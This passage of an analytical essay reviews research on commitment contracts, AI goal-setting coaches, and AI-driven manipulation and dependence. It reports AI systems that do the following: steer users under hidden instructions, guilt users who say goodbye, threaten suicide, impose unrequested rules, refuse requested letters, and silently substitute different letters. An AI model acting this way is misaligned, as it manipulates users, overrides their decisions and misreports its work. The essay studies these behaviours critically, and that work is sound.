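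Evidence on food also suggests that the people who most need a commitment may not choose one. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014) compared what people ordered in advance from a grocery delivery programme with what they chose on the spot. About half accepted an offer to make their advance choices binding. Those whose choices changed more were less likely to accept, perhaps because they didn't expect to change their minds.

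Take-up may also depend on how researchers ask. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, list more than 50 studies in which take-up ranges from 11 to 93 percent. It tends to be highest when people rank their options and lowest when they have to price them. Because the studies also differ in their participants and contracts, Suchy and Toussaert propose asking the same people about the same choices in three ways, twice each. If someone's answer changes from one week to the next, an assistant should hesitate to enforce the first answer.

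### A preset commitment

When an assistant offers a commitment, it may also suggest the terms. In *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, Bhattacharya, Garber and Goldhaber-Fiebert (2015) tested default contract lengths with more than 4,000 people who signed exercise contracts on stickK. The website randomly preset the length at 8, 12 or 20 weeks, and users could change it with a click.

| Preset length | Average length of signed contracts | Average weeks completed successfully | Signed another contract within 90 days |
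|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 3.2 | 4.3% |
| 12 weeks | 14.0 weeks | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| 20 weeks | 18.8 weeks | 4.3 | 5.8% |

The longer default didn't discourage people from signing, and it led them to complete about one more week of exercise than the 8-week default did. But it also lengthened the average contract by 6.3 weeks, so people failed in roughly five more weeks as well. Most lost no money, because only 23 percent of contracts had any at stake. People who staked money risked an average of $23 a week. If they failed as often as everyone else, the longer default cost each of them about $120 more. They may have failed less often, since they had more to lose, and some may have thought the extra exercise was worth the money.

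Bhattacharya and colleagues recognize that more exercise doesn't necessarily make people better off. In their model, a user may be almost indifferent between a short and a long contract when she signs, but the choice can make a large difference to her later. A longer contract may build a habit she is glad to have, or it may make her exercise on days she would rather not. They also assume that everyone who signs understands her own present bias, which the evidence from the Philippines and from the gym makes doubtful.

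The trial also complicates the self-binding view, which lets an assistant enforce a rule the user wrote. A user who accepts a 20-week contract might have accepted 8 weeks just as readily. Her agreement is good evidence that she wants to exercise but weak evidence that she wants to risk money for 20 weeks. The website could leave the box empty, or preset a short contract and ask at the end whether she wants to continue. Asking again would probably reduce the extra exercise, because some people would stop.

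### When a commitment shows what someone wants

An experiment in Peru shows that it is hard to infer a person's wishes from a commitment alone. Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, offered a snack to people who were about to have a blood test. The day before, participants could commit to a snack or wait until after the test to choose, and 68.5 percent wanted to commit. Explaining to some of them why people commit in advance made no significant difference. The researchers then overrode the decisions of a randomly chosen group, so some people who had wanted to commit had to choose after the test.

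This reduced healthy choices among people who had committed to a healthy snack and increased them among those who had committed to an unhealthy one. Favara and colleagues conclude that commitment devices need careful targeting, because holding people to their choices can hinder healthy eating as well as promote it.

The result doesn't show that commitment protects people from temptation. Suppose 100 people commit to fruit and 100 to biscuits, and on the day 30 in each group want the other snack. If the researchers enforce the commitments, everybody in the first group eats fruit and nobody in the second does. If people choose on the spot, 70 in the first group and 30 in the second eat fruit. Favara and colleagues found this pattern, yet nobody in the example has a problem with self-control. Temptation would be a better explanation if many more people switched from fruit to biscuits than the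 other way round. And a person who commits to biscuits is presumably not protecting herself from biscuits, but may just like to have the matter settled.

A commitment is better evidence if the person has given something up for it, as Schilbach's drinkers did, or has seen her own record before choosing it. If Ruth knows she went to the gym 7 times last month and chooses a target of 8 with a $4 penalty, she probably understands what she is signing. If she chooses a target of 16 with a $1 penalty, her assistant should ask how she expects to manage it.

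The best evidence that a commitment serves Ruth is that she chooses the same terms again after living with them. Two-thirds of the Philippine savers who completed their plans asked for another contract, compared with fewer than half of all clients. This suggests the contract suited most of the people who kept it. An assistant could offer Ruth a one-week contract with a small stake, show her what happened and ask whether she wants another. It shouldn't renew the contract by default, because she might let it continue for the same reason employees stay at the wrong contribution rate.

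Experience doesn't always teach people what they need to know. John notes that someone may have learned from years of trying that she can't save on her own, and still not know how she will behave under a contract. She may also prefer a flattering explanation of her failures. If Ruth pays the $1 penalty five times and blames the weather each time, her signing a sixth time is little evidence that the contract helps her. The assistant could tell her that she has paid $5 and made no visits, and ask whether she wants a larger penalty, an easier target or no contract.

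In the example, she misses visits because the penalty is too small, even though each one is worth the effort to her. But someone who discovers that she hates the gym would leave the same record of missed visits and penalties. The assistant can't tell these cases apart by counting breaches, so it should ask her about the goal before suggesting another way to enforce it.

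## Can an assistant strengthen follow-through without taking over the goal?

A commitment contract charges Ruth when she misses a gym visit, but it doesn't help her choose a goal or plan her week. An assistant can help with both and ask her on Sunday how the week went. This might help her through felt accountability, the sense that she will have to explain her progress, whether to a person or to an assistant. It might also weaken her psychological ownership, the sense that the goal is her own. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026.

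### A coach that helped people set goals

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to one of three ways of setting three goals for the coming month. One group just typed their goals into an app. Another first answered written questions about their career, priorities and the activities that gave them energy. The third discussed much the same topics with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and set their goals with its help. These conversations lasted 22 minutes on average.

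Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan" from 1 to 7. Among the 323 who came back and passed the attention checks, average progress was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The difference between the coach and no support was 0.33 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen coach user would report more progress than a randomly chosen person without support about 59 percent of the time. The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending twenty minutes thinking about one's goals, which people can do without a chatbot.

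The comparison with the questionnaire may be biased against the coach. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 gave up before the end. Those who finished may have been unusually persistent, and so better at pursuing their goals.

The coach increased users' sense that the system would hold them accountable for achieving their goals. Coach users rated their agreement just under 4 out of 7, compared with about 3.4 for questionnaire users, so even with the coach the typical user was roughly neutral. After two weeks, the difference had almost disappeared.

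Schimpf and colleagues also estimated how much accountability contributed to progress. The coach raised accountability by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire, and people who felt one point more accountable reported 0.29 points more progress. The product of these, an indirect effect of 0.15 points, was statistically significant, but the overall difference in progress, 0.11 points, was not.

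The 0.29 is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the coach but could not randomly assign feelings of accountability. People who already meant to work hard may have felt more accountable. Those who felt accountable to the app may also have reported their progress more favorably, since nobody checked what they had done. When the researchers compared the coach with no support, they found no clear indirect effect, even though the difference in accountability was larger. The trial is decent evidence that a short conversation can make people feel accountable, but weaker evidence that this feeling gets them to do more.

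### Goals that a language model wrote

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI writes people's goals for them. They recruited 470 American adults who had made no New Year's resolutions and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote their own three goals. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned their text into three first-person goals, which they had to retype word for word.

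Another AI model rated whether the goals were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Human raters who checked 90 of them also preferred the model's goals by a wide margin. The other measures were participants' own ratings.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
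| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Agreement that the goal "reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned, at similar rates in both groups. They also remembered their own goals better than the model's, although the model's had more numbers and deadlines.

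People with little general confidence in their abilities lost the most ownership. For those one standard deviation below average in confidence, the loss of ownership accounted for a 1.57-point drop in commitment, compared with 1.01 points for those one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because they expect unconfident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help. They base that expectation on earlier research, since their own participants didn't choose whether to get help.

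Ownership seems to explain only about a third of the difference in whether people acted, and that estimate is very uncertain. The model may also have chosen the wrong goals. It had people's accounts of last year, but nobody had asked them what they wanted to do next. Someone who described an exhausting year at work might have received a goal about evening walks when she wanted a new job. People who wrote their own goals could also pick something they had already started, and one concrete action was enough to count as acting.

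The experiment therefore combined choosing a goal, wording it and refusing to let the user change it, which an assistant could do separately. In a clearer test, everyone would name three aims, and researchers would randomly assign either the person or the model to word them. Half of those who received the model's wording could be allowed to edit it. The study also had no group without goals, so it can't show whether the model's goals were worse than having no goals.

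### How much authorship matters

The questionnaire group in the first trial and the people who wrote their own goals in the second followed roughly the same process, reflecting in writing and then setting goals. Leon's users did about as well as people who worked that way, while people who received finished goals did much worse. This suggests that an assistant can help with a goal without weakening follow-through if the person still chooses the goal. The evidence is indirect, because the two trials recruited different people, asked for different kinds of goals and measured success differently.

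Leon also shows that a program can influence a goal without writing it. The researchers asked for career goals, but 40 percent of the goals that Leon's users set concerned something else, such as fitness or money, compared with 11 percent with the questionnaire and 13 percent with no support. Leon had instructions to follow users' own priorities if they resisted the career theme, so it may have helped people say what they really cared about. But its users might have set different goals if it had asked different questions. Those who set at least one goal outside their career gave more personal reasons for their goals, which favours the first explanation, although they may have differed from the others to begin with.

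Chi and colleagues recommend that an assistant start from the user's draft, suggest revisions and ask, "Does this feel like your goal?" They suggest giving people with little confidence more prompts, examples and choices instead of a finished goal. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

Optimizing for a feeling of ownership is also risky. People value things more when they have put work into them, so an assistant could choose Ruth's goal, let her fill in the date, and still get her to say the goal feels like her own. On the self-binding view, she should also be able to say why she wants the goal and what the assistant will do to hold her to it.

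### Better plans and weaker intentions

Help can have a downside even when people choose their own goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave each of 543 people in the UK one of five chatbots. All five prompted users for a personal goal and an if-then plan, which links a situation to an action, such as "If I have finished work on Tuesday, I will walk to the gym."

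The simplest chatbot was in effect a form with two questions. Another used fixed messages to guide people through the task in small steps. The other three added a language model that gave tailored examples, feedback on what was missing, or both. For instance, the feedback version asked for a deadline if someone's goal had none.

| Chatbot | How specific the goal was (0–4) | Quality of the if-then plan (0–4) | Intention to act |
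|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Guidance alone helped a good deal, and feedback helped further. Suggestions didn't help when added to guidance alone. They made goals slightly more specific when combined with feedback, but didn't improve the plans, so most of the benefit came from guiding people and asking them to improve their own answers. But people who used the full chatbot reported a weaker intention to act than those who filled in the form. They also reported slightly less commitment, though that difference may be due to chance.

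Schimpf, Maier and colleagues offer several explanations. The chatbot may have made the goal feel less like the person's own, or it may have made the effort more obvious, since it is easier to be keen on getting fit than on getting up at six every Tuesday. If it made the effort more obvious, the weaker intention could be an improvement on the reasons view, because the person would better understand what she was agreeing to. The study ended right after people set their goals, so it can't show whether they did less, or whether those who lost interest had good reason to. Leon's users, who also set more specific goals, showed no significant loss of commitment.

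### An exercise coach

Once someone has a goal, an assistant can help with the steps. *Bloom* (Jörke, Genc and colleagues, 2026) tested a Stanford University exercise app on 54 Apple Watch owners who wanted to be more active. Everyone made weekly plans, received notifications and had a picture of a garden on their phone that grew as they completed workouts. About half also had a chatbot coach, "Beebo", which helped them make and change their plans.

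Over four weeks, participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before. The share who reached the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31 to 74 percent with Beebo and from 41 to 71 percent without it. The study was too small to detect a modest difference between the groups. It also had no group without the app, so some of the increase may have occurred because participants had joined a paid study and knew researchers could see their activity.

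Beebo may have changed attitudes more than behaviour. Participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the chatbot and 0.8 without it. Enjoyment, measured separately, rose about equally, by 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, so the results are only suggestive.

In interviews, people in both groups mostly said that the plans, the garden and the notifications kept them accountable. Few gave the chatbot, Beebo, the main credit, though some liked that it asked how a workout had gone. Participants valued Beebo most when a plan went wrong, because it could move a session to another day or suggest walking in a shopping mall when it rained. One participant said she felt encouraged rather than guilty. Others wanted more pressure, and one complained that the program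 was "talking me out of doing the work".

Beebo's help with planning doesn't seem to have hurt follow-through, since people completed 87 percent of their planned exercise with it and 83 percent without it. This fits the idea that it's less of a problem for an assistant to write the steps than to write the goal. Participants had joined because they wanted to exercise more, and unlike the people who had to retype GPT-5.2's goals, they could change any plan they disliked. They made about seven changes a week.

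### Human coaches and AI coaches

Few studies compare AI coaches with human ones. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues describe a trial by Nicky Terblanche and others in which people with a chatbot coach reached their goals about as well as people with a human coach. Both groups did better than people who received only written information. In another study, on adopting new technology, chatbots that used a language model were no better than scripted ones at helping people set goals.

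*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, by Shenoi, Li and colleagues, compared conversations with a language model called Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. In role-play sessions, 18 adults each talked to all three, and an expert rated the transcripts. When participants talked about whether to change, a median of 91 percent of what they said to Aimi favoured change, compared with 73 percent with the human and 67 percent with the chatbot. But they rated their experience of all three about equally. The human coach had only about ten hours of online training and a two-day refresher, and the study didn't measure whether anybody exercised more.

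The method is interesting for the reasons view because the reasons come from the user. But the coach selects among them, dwelling on her reasons for change and steering her away from her reasons against it. If Ruth gives three reasons to go to the gym and three to stay at home, and the assistant discusses only the first three, the reasons are her own but she has not weighed them all. She may want that if she has already decided to exercise, but if she is still deciding, the assistant should take her doubts equally seriously.

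### Watching for distraction

An assistant can also watch what its user does and remind her of what she meant to do. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built a program that asks what someone plans to do on her computer, checks her screen every two seconds and sends a notification if she seems to be doing something else. It can tell a lecture on YouTube from a football match on the same site, which an ordinary website blocker can't.

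Twenty-two people each spent a week with this assistant, a week with a simple reminder of their stated intention and a week with a program that only recorded their activity, in random order. They were off task for an estimated 10.4 percent of their time with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the reminder, a difference of nearly four minutes an hour. The same kind of AI scoring triggered the notifications and produced these estimates, so part of the difference may come from people learning what the assistant counted as work. But people also rated their own activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44 out of 5) than with the reminder (4.23).

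Participants found the assistant more disruptive than the reminder, and about half raised privacy concerns. One participant turned the assistant off to make payments. A few said being recorded made them feel monitored, which affected how they behaved.

The program leaves the goal almost entirely to the user. If she wants to spend an hour resting with videos, it treats a message from work as a distraction. But the researchers also show it encouraging a user who has typed that he intends to hack into a hospital's server, and prompting him to return to the task when he opens a lesson on ethics. Even a strict defender of the self-binding view would presumably want to limit which intentions an assistant helps people keep.

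### Is accountability to a program a reason or a pressure?

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant she will go to the gym three times this week, and it replies that it will ask on Sunday how she got on. On Saturday she is tired but goes anyway. Perhaps the thought of Sunday's question reminded her why she wanted to exercise, or perhaps she dreaded admitting she hadn't gone. She would agree in both cases that the assistant was holding her accountable, so the scale in the career-coach trial can't separate the two motives.

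That trial asked people why they were pursuing their goals, adding points for interest and personal importance and subtracting points for guilt and outside pressure. The coach didn't noticeably change this score, so there is no sign that it made people act mainly from guilt. But after two weeks, participants who felt more accountable scored slightly lower. The correlation was −0.15 and doesn't show which caused the other.

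On the reasons view, it matters what Ruth thinks she owes. If she promises to meet a friend at the gym, she has a good reason to go, because the friend will be waiting. Her assistant has presumably made no plans that depend on her. If the company gives the assistant a hurt tone to make her feel she has let it down, that guilt wouldn't fit the situation, and trying to produce it counts as manipulation on Noggle's definition. An honest check-in is different because the assistant really will ask, so she is right to expect it, and the question prompts her to think about whether the plan is working.

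A defender of the self-binding view would ask whether Ruth wanted the check-in. If she did, it is a soft commitment, and unlike the $4 gym contract, it lets her say she is ill without losing money. The drawback is that she can also give a poor excuse without penalty. Leon's users hadn't asked anyone to hold them to their goals. On this view, an assistant should offer to check in, wait for a yes, and let the user cancel at a calm moment.

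Libertarian paternalists would accept check-ins if Ruth could easily refuse them. She can probably turn off a notification with one tap, but she may find it awkward to tell a friendly coach that she has given up. The more accountable she feels, the harder it becomes to leave, even though the steps for leaving haven't changed. So she should be able to stop the check-ins without explaining herself in the chat.

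Someone who holds the non-domination view would ask who else sees Ruth's answers. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that employers could use such coaches to support many workers cheaply. If Ruth's manager can read that she missed her goals, the friendly question on Sunday is also supervision. How the company makes money matters too. Users with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as those without Beebo, with no clear gain in exercise, and a company that earns money from time spent in its app could call that a success.

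### What progress leaves out

These trials mostly measure whether people act on the goals they set at the start, but agency also includes revising goals. They score someone as a failure if she decides after a week that she doesn't want a promotion and stops working towards it, but as a success if she keeps going only because she is embarrassed to tell the coach. An assistant trained on such scores might become good at keeping people to goals they no longer want.

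A better trial would last for months, because the coach's advantage over the questionnaire in accountability had almost disappeared after two weeks. Researchers would check records such as gym entries or card balances as well as people's own reports. They would also ask participants whether they had kept, changed or dropped their goals, why, and whether they were glad they had. The assistant could ask the same thing at every check-in by offering "I've changed my mind" as an ordinary answer.

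Such a trial should also follow people who stop using the app. The 2026 trials recruited participants mostly from online panels, and the researchers paid them and invited them back. That may itself have made them feel accountable, whichever version they used. Someone who downloads a coach on her own can delete it after three days, and the company may never learn whether she gave up on her goal or no longer needed help.

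## When does an assistant's help become manipulation or dependence?

The researchers who built those coaches wanted people to reach their own goals. A company could use the same friendly manner to pursue an aim it hides from its users. Even without a hidden aim, an assistant can end up making decisions its user would rather have made herself.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI assistant about either purchases or emotional problems. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products well beyond what the buyer needed. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before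 and after the conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had hidden instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of hidden aim, plus manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
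|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

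For harmful purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent with the one that had a hidden aim, which is a large gap. The choices were all hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Adding tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, which suggests that a company can steer its customers without knowing any psychology. An auditor who searched the second assistant's instructions for forbidden tactics might find none, although that assistant did about as much damage as the third. Tactics may still matter, because each group had only about 40 people, and a language model with a hidden aim may come up with similar tactics by itself.

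The tactics made people more suspicious. When people were considering purchases, 29 percent of those who talked to the third assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 percent for the second and nobody for the neutral one. When they discussed emotional problems, fewer than 10 percent in any group did.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found something similar on a larger scale. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who were considering a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They gave one version of the model a covert goal, such as getting people to put more money into a riskier fund, and told it not to deceive them. They told another version to pursue its goal with manipulative techniques. A third group used no AI and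 read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies from the version of the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8 percent from the version given only a covert goal. Yet on most measures the two versions did about equally well at changing people's minds and getting them to act. On average, people changed less in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, though the model may have used those appeals more often on people who were already resisting.

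More than nine in ten replies from the version with only a covert goal contained none of these cues, so much of its influence may have come from ordinary arguments for one side. On the reasons view, even true arguments can be a problem if the user doesn't know that the assistant picked them to make a sale.

A developer can't rely on one test per model either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares leading models in several settings and finds no stable tendency to manipulate. In tasks that encouraged models to misrepresent what they would do, the models deceived more when manipulation earned a reward and when the user was permissive about it. In tasks that encouraged false claims about facts, the difficulty of the manipulation mattered most. So a model that is honest as a health coach might still mislead people when selling insurance.

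### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model simulated the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app.

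Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some replies were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, and others were hints about something she would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, but one app can't show whether that explains the difference.

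The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
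| Pretending to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A complaint that it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people longest, adding 82 seconds on average. If that happened every evening, it would add up to about eight hours a year. In a sample of the conversations that continued, only 4 percent of people reacted negatively to the hint, compared with 33 percent when the chatbot pretended to grab them.

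Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to reply to all the manipulative messages. Three-quarters of those in the sample repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, but guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and that needy or coercive language did the most harm. A company that learned from such complaints might drop the pleas but keep having its chatbot hint that it has one more thing to say. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends that chatbots never express neediness or distress when a user leaves, and that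 they let conversations end naturally. The second recommendation is essential because such hints needn't sound needy, so the first might not rule them out.

Longer relationships can produce stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common this is, because the group was small and the researchers recruited it partly from people who had posted about their experiences.

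*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

Knowing about a tactic can weaken it. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) began avoiding character chatbots after learning how they manipulate users who are saying goodbye. By Strudler's test, this suggests the tactic had depended on the user's ignorance. But conversational tactics are harder to spot than a pre-ticked box, because a program can invent a new one for each conversation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), there is little evidence on whether warnings during a conversation change what users do.

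### Asking an assistant for permission

Users can also become dependent on an assistant that puts no pressure on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

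- Reality distortion, where the assistant could lead a user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion, where she lets it decide what is right or good.
- Action distortion, where she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner.

Each form had four levels. For value judgements, a user in a mild case occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, in a moderate case regularly lets it decide what is right, and in a severe case systematically leaves moral judgements to it. Claude itself did the rating, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a mild case as moderate still counts as agreement.

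Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer at that severity, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any form appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

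One group of conversations, rated moderate, looks like accountability coaching gone wrong. Users discussed their spending, drug and alcohol use, dating, careers, gaming and social media over ten to more than 200 exchanges. The assistant told them what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid rules. Users asked whether their choices were okay and promised to follow its advice. They often adopted its rules as their own standards, with no sign of independent reasoning.

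The assistant also decided what counted as good behaviour, unlike in an ordinary check-in. Nobody forced this on the users, who kept asking for the assistant's verdict.

Suppose Ruth has set herself a limit of $200 a month for going out and has spent $90 so far this month. She asks her assistant whether she can spend $60 on dinner with a friend. It can tell her that the dinner fits her limit and leaves $50, which applies a rule she wrote. If it says instead that she shouldn't eat in restaurants until she has paid off her credit card, it has decided for her that paying off the card matters more than dinner with her friend. She might accept this and ask next week about a taxi, then about a haircut. Her card balance could fall while she makes fewer of her own decisions about money.

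The self-binding view requires that Ruth knowingly adopted the second rule, and "You're right, I'll do it" is weak evidence that she did. Better evidence would be that she had set a date to review the rule and sometimes decided against the assistant's advice.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat asking permission as harmful in itself, and a person who has gambled away her wages may be wise to have someone approve every purchase. In severe cases of dependence, however, users asked whether to shower or eat first and said they couldn't make decisions without the assistant. The researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether a user's questions had spread from large decisions to small ones over months.

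### High ratings and later regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Some users, for instance, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately wished they had used their own words. But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because most of them still believed it. The low ratings partly reflect the method, since the researchers counted regret as one of the signs that a user had acted against their values. They could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation,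 so people who felt it a month later would count as satisfied.

This is a problem for developers who train assistants on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how common such replies were, so the model did little to encourage or prevent them.

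### When old conversations override new instructions

An assistant that remembers its user may hold her to things she never asked it to enforce. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six language models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive asked for a letter that went against the view the conversation had supported, such as one offering Alex the job back.

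The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45. In most of the other 41, Sonnet replied with a request for the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same kinds of request in new conversations and wrote all 130 letters, so the earlier discussion seems to be why the models didn't write some of the letters. Of the letters they wrote after a discussion, 36 percent contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases.

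In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained that email. Another 36 announced a pause or delay instead, and the remaining 45 withheld the email.

Yang tested how such behaviour affects people by having 360 Americans manage an imaginary $10,000 investment with a scripted assistant. Participants first wrote a letter supporting the investment. When a major investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

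| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation letter | Sent a letter suspending the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

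People who received the substituted letter were no more likely to think the assistant had questioned their decision than those who got what they asked for. They could read the letter but had to request changes instead of editing it themselves.

Some people may have been happy with the substitution, since even when the assistant simply obeyed, 43 percent said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. But 11 of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter still said they wanted to cancel, so the letter contradicted their stated wishes.

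Open questioning is more honest, but it also reduced the number of people who acted. Even asking people whether they wanted to hear the assistant's view had this effect. An assistant that pauses before every change of plan would therefore favour the old plan, much as a pause before purchases favours saving.

Schrage's charter also lets an agent question a new instruction, but the user writes the charter herself. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, it reminded him of the rule and declined, and he was delighted. The models in the experiments had only their own interpretation of what the user had said before, not a rule the user had set.

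The models could have written what the user asked for and put their objections next to it. When the simulated executive invited their opinions, 268 of 270 responses gave a view based on the earlier discussion, including all 45 from GPT-5.5, which had already written every letter.

### Testing for the warning signs

These studies suggest four warning signs that a developer could measure. Each also has an innocent explanation, so a count alone won't be enough.

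| Warning sign | A possible test | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure rises when the user wants to stop | Compare replies to "goodbye" or "cancel this" with replies to ordinary messages | The user would lose unsaved work |
| The user seeks permission | Count how often she asks for approval, how small the decisions are and how often she disagrees | She is checking a purchase against her own budget |
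| Old instructions outlive new ones | Give the same instruction in a long conversation and a new one, then compare the results | She asked the assistant to keep enforcing the old rule |
| High ratings precede regret | Ask about the same advice again a month later | The advice was sound but she was unlucky |

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides one way to carry out the first test. An AI model checks conversations for cliffhangers, unfinished topics, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and other tactics that prolong contact beyond what the user asked for. By this standard, a Sunday check-in that Ruth requested should pass, but a hint on Saturday night that the assistant has noticed something about her should not.

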